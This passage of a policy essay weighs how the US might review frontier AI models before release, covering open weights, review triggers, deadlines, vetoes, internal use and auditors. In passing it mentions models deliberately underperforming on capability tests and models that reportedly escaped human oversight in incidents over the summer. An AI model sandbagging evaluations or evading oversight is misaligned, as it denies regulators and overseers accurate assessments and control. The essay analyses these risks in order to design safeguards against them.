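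MacCarthy also wants to ban models that fail review. Critics say a ban would stop only law-abiding users, because copies spread around the world within minutes. He answers that the government could enforce it where people get or run the weights, such as Hugging Face and the big cloud companies. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, agrees that controls can still work after publication, but only if they target the right chokepoints.

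Controls on hosts and cloud providers would stop banks and hospitals from using a banned model much more reliably than they would stop attackers, who can run a copy on their own computers. MacCarthy compares a ban to laws on guns and laws against child pornography. The second comparison is closer, because it also involves files, which can be copied for free, unlike guns. Those laws make the files harder to find but don't eliminate them. That isn't enough protection against a model that could help someone start a pandemic, so most of the protection has to come from testing before publication.

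Supporters of open models worry that such tests would discourage publication. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that a mix of open and closed models helps defensive tools spread. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, writes for OpenAI that safety rules should not become "open-weights policy by another name". He adds that most open models compete on cost and control rather than on frontier capability. If he is right, the dispute is mainly about the few most capable open models.

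Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) proposes giving leading developers the protection from antitrust law that they want so that they can cooperate against security threats and the copying of their models. In return, they would publish the weights of capable models on a predictable schedule, once those models had passed an independent risk evaluation. They could then no longer avoid a test by publishing, because they would have to pass one first. But a company that didn't want the protection would have no new duties, and a fixed schedule could put pressure on evaluators to pass a model whose safety was in doubt.

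If review covered open models, developers couldn't escape it by publishing weights, but they might build smaller models instead. The weaker developer in the earlier invented example earned $182 million by publishing an exempt model. If it had to wait four weeks and pay the same $5 million in costs, it would earn $149 million from the open model. It would earn about $176 million from a staged release of a closed model and about $177 million from a smaller closed model below the threshold. Equal coverage therefore works best with a trigger that a developer can't avoid by shrinking its model.

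The FRONTIER Act's July text partly deals with companies that sell a model through their servers first and publish its weights later. It lists the release of weights among the changes that can require a new public report, but it does not impose a waiting period. An emergency order would also cover altered versions of a banned model, but it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act with them. Anyone else who had already downloaded the weights could keep using them.

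A compulsory licence for weights could also face a challenge under the First Amendment, which protects free speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, says it is unclear whether weights count as speech but thinks any licensing scheme should include First Amendment protections anyway. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court required censors to decide quickly and to go to court if they wanted to stop a film. Similar limits on an AI regulator would also make its reviews more predictable for developers.

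### Capability, compute or company size?

If a compute threshold triggers review, developers can avoid it by training below the threshold, which gets easier as training methods improve. The FRONTIER Act's July text does not account for this, because officials could raise its threshold of 10^26 operations by regulation but not lower it.

A company's size is harder to disguise. Anthropic proposes covering developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The spending test would cover a start-up that spends that much but has no sales. Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, a "large" developer must have both spent at least $1 billion on AI and earned more than $50 million over three years, so the same start-up would escape the heavier duties. A size trigger on its own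 would miss a small company with an unusually efficient training method, and it could make a large company review harmless models.

A capability trigger matches the danger best, because a developer can avoid it only by making the model less capable or by hiding what it can do. But someone has to test a model to find out whether it is covered, and testers don't agree on how to measure some dangers. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, an Institute for Security and Technology critique of OpenAI's blueprint, Khan (2026) points out that there is no accepted way to measure loss of control or AI systems' ability to improve themselves. The blueprint also relies on the term "severe risk" without defining it.

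Lawmakers could require developers above a certain size to submit their models, then use a short capability test to decide which models need a full review. A big developer then couldn't avoid submitting a model by making it smaller, and its weaker models would go through quickly. It would still have a reason to make a model perform badly on the short test, so the testers would need enough access to the model to detect this.

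Developers could also submit a well-guarded version of a model for review and later sell one with fewer safeguards. Under Anthropic's proposal, a developer would have to publish a new safety report whenever it released a model with much weaker safeguards than an earlier model of similar ability. The same condition could trigger a new review.

### A deadline or a veto?

OpenAI wants the law to give CAISI a fixed time to finish each evaluation. If CAISI ran out of time or staff, the developer could release the model without penalty. The developer would also have to publish the findings and say how it had responded.

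OpenAI's "mandatory" evaluation would let a developer release its model automatically if CAISI missed the deadline. Khan objects that such an evaluation is closer to advice. It would put the least pressure on developers when CAISI was busiest, and a lawsuit after a disaster can't undo the harm. Khan suggests giving CAISI a limited extension when it misses the deadline.

A deadline removes the fear of an endless review, which was a strong reason to build smaller models in the earlier example. But a developer could then avoid scrutiny by submitting a model when testers are overloaded, or by answering their questions slowly until time runs out. The agency could prevent some of this by starting the review period only when it has everything it asked for. Deadlines may also make officials rush, though the evidence from drug reviews is disputed.

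A limited extension need not change the developer's decision much. Suppose the standard review takes four weeks and one in ten gets two more weeks. The average review then takes 4.2 weeks, and the leading developer in the earlier example would earn about $444 million from a staged release, compared with $442 million from a smaller model. If every review took six weeks, the staged release would earn $413 million, so the smaller model would be the better choice.

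The best argument for a veto is that some harms are too large to compensate anyone for afterwards. But officials might use it for reasons unrelated to safety. Sexton supports a veto but thinks the shutdown of Fable 5 shows this danger. The shutdown followed another company's report of a way around the model's safeguards, not a systematic evaluation. The administration later lifted the restrictions but never explained what had changed. Developers can't tell from such a decision what they should fix.

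The July text of the FRONTIER Act would give the commerce secretary a more limited power. The secretary could respond to an imminent catastrophic risk with a provisional order, which would usually lapse after 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only after making a new finding. Each order would have to include the conditions for lifting it. The bill would also bar the government from using any other law to restrict a model because of such a risk, which would have ruled out using export controls for that purpose.

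Anthropic lists further limits that lawmakers could choose from. The agency might have to go to court to impose a penalty, or it might be allowed to act only on specific violations, such as a missing evaluation or an evaluator's finding of significant danger. It would also have to treat equally capable models alike. These limits would give honest developers less reason to fear a veto. But requiring approval before every release, as in the MONITOR Act, would still encourage companies to keep their best models for themselves or look for ways to stay below the threshold that triggers review.

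Officials could lower the cost of either system by allowing a preview during the review. In the earlier example, a preview recovered $12 million of the leading developer's losses over four weeks. It would also give defenders their head start sooner. But a preview could grow to include thousands of paying customers, so a rule would need to limit the number of users or restrict the preview to defensive work. Officials would also have to accept that some people outside the government would use the model before the tests were complete.

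### Should the criteria be public?

If developers knew exactly which tests officials would use, they could train a model to do well on those tests without making it safer. A detailed public list of dangerous hacking tasks might also help attackers. These are good reasons to keep the test questions secret, but they don't justify hiding the rest of the American framework.

More than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House in September to publish the review framework. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports their argument that secrecy entrenches the biggest developers while everyone else works without knowing the rules. The advantage is probably small today, because the framework covers only a few leading closed models. Secrecy would matter more to a start-up approaching the frontier, which could not tell its investors whether a review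 would apply or what it would involve. That could push the start-up to sell itself to a company that knows the rules.

The government could publish which models need review, which documents developers must submit, how long a review can take and the grounds for refusal, while keeping the individual test questions secret. Uncertainty would then give companies less reason to avoid review. Some might aim just below a published capability threshold, but that would at least make their models less dangerous.

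### Before internal use or before sale?

In September a group of organisations asked the Senate for more examination of models before companies deploy them "both internally and externally". Their letter, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), cited the summer's incidents, in which models had escaped human oversight.

Reviewing internal use could catch such incidents earlier and would make it harder for a company to avoid review by submitting only a smaller model distilled from the one it keeps. The main objection is that internal use has no launch date. Staff may start using parts of a model while it is still in training, and a 30-day wait before each new version would hold up research, including safety research. A company could also call its ordinary use of a model "testing" to avoid the rule.

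Regular reporting suits internal use better than a waiting period. The FRONTIER Act's July text would require large developers to send the government a summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. Auditors of the very largest developers would also have to cover internal use, and an emergency order could stop that use. Anthropic proposes that developers publish a risk report every six months that includes any internal model substantially riskier than the ones they sell. Six months is a long time when the lead in AI changes every few weeks, and Anthropic accepts that reports may need to become more frequent.

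Companies can also do some of the review themselves. Lehane says OpenAI made GPT-6 Astra pass an alignment test before its staff could use it more widely. An outside evaluator could check that the company ran such a test, without making every new version wait for an official review.

### Who should do the testing?

CAISI has a budget of $15 million, which Sexton considers too small for reliable, systematic tests. He wants Congress to give it at least $100 million a year, as the America First Policy Institute and an earlier House draft also proposed. Khan counts roughly five frontier developers, so $100 million would be about $20 million per developer. The leading developer in the invented example would lose about that much by waiting one extra week without a preview. If the extra funding made each review even slightly faster, it could be worth far more to the industry than it cost taxpayers.

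Money alone may not be enough. Khan expects the hardest parts to be hiring experts, whom AI companies can pay more, and building secure computers for classified work. Many of those experts will have worked for the companies they test, so CAISI would need rules on conflicts of interest. Khan also warns Congress not to override state laws before CAISI can do the job, since developers would then face no working review.

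Government testers can use classified information, and the developer doesn't pay them. But Sexton worries that a government agency could be slow and that the White House could interfere. Private auditors might be faster and further from politics, but they have a reason to please the companies that pay them. Khan thinks government testers could be quicker to set up than a new industry of auditors, because there are so few developers to cover.

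Resident evaluators, who work with a company throughout the year, could shorten the wait before a release because they would already know the model. The FRONTIER Act's July text comes close to this by requiring the largest developers to hire a licensed auditor for continuous assessment. The auditor would have access to staff, systems and unredacted records, and would report at least every six months. King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, likes the approach because the law would not set technical standards that soon go out of date. Sexton objects that the July text never requires anyone to decide before release whether a model should be blocked.

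A resident evaluator makes it harder for a developer to show officials a safer model than the one its staff or customers use. But developers could choose the most lenient evaluator. Anthropic suggests that the government rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random, and that the industry pay them from a common fund. The FRONTIER Act's July text lets each developer choose its auditor. An auditor could lose its licence if a model it approved turned out to be badly protected, but victims of a disaster could sue it only for wilful misconduct.

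CAISI could combine the two approaches by running a short classified test before release and relying on resident evaluators for the rest. But private auditors may be in place first. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body called the SI Force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026, before Congress has decided who should be allowed to do the audits.
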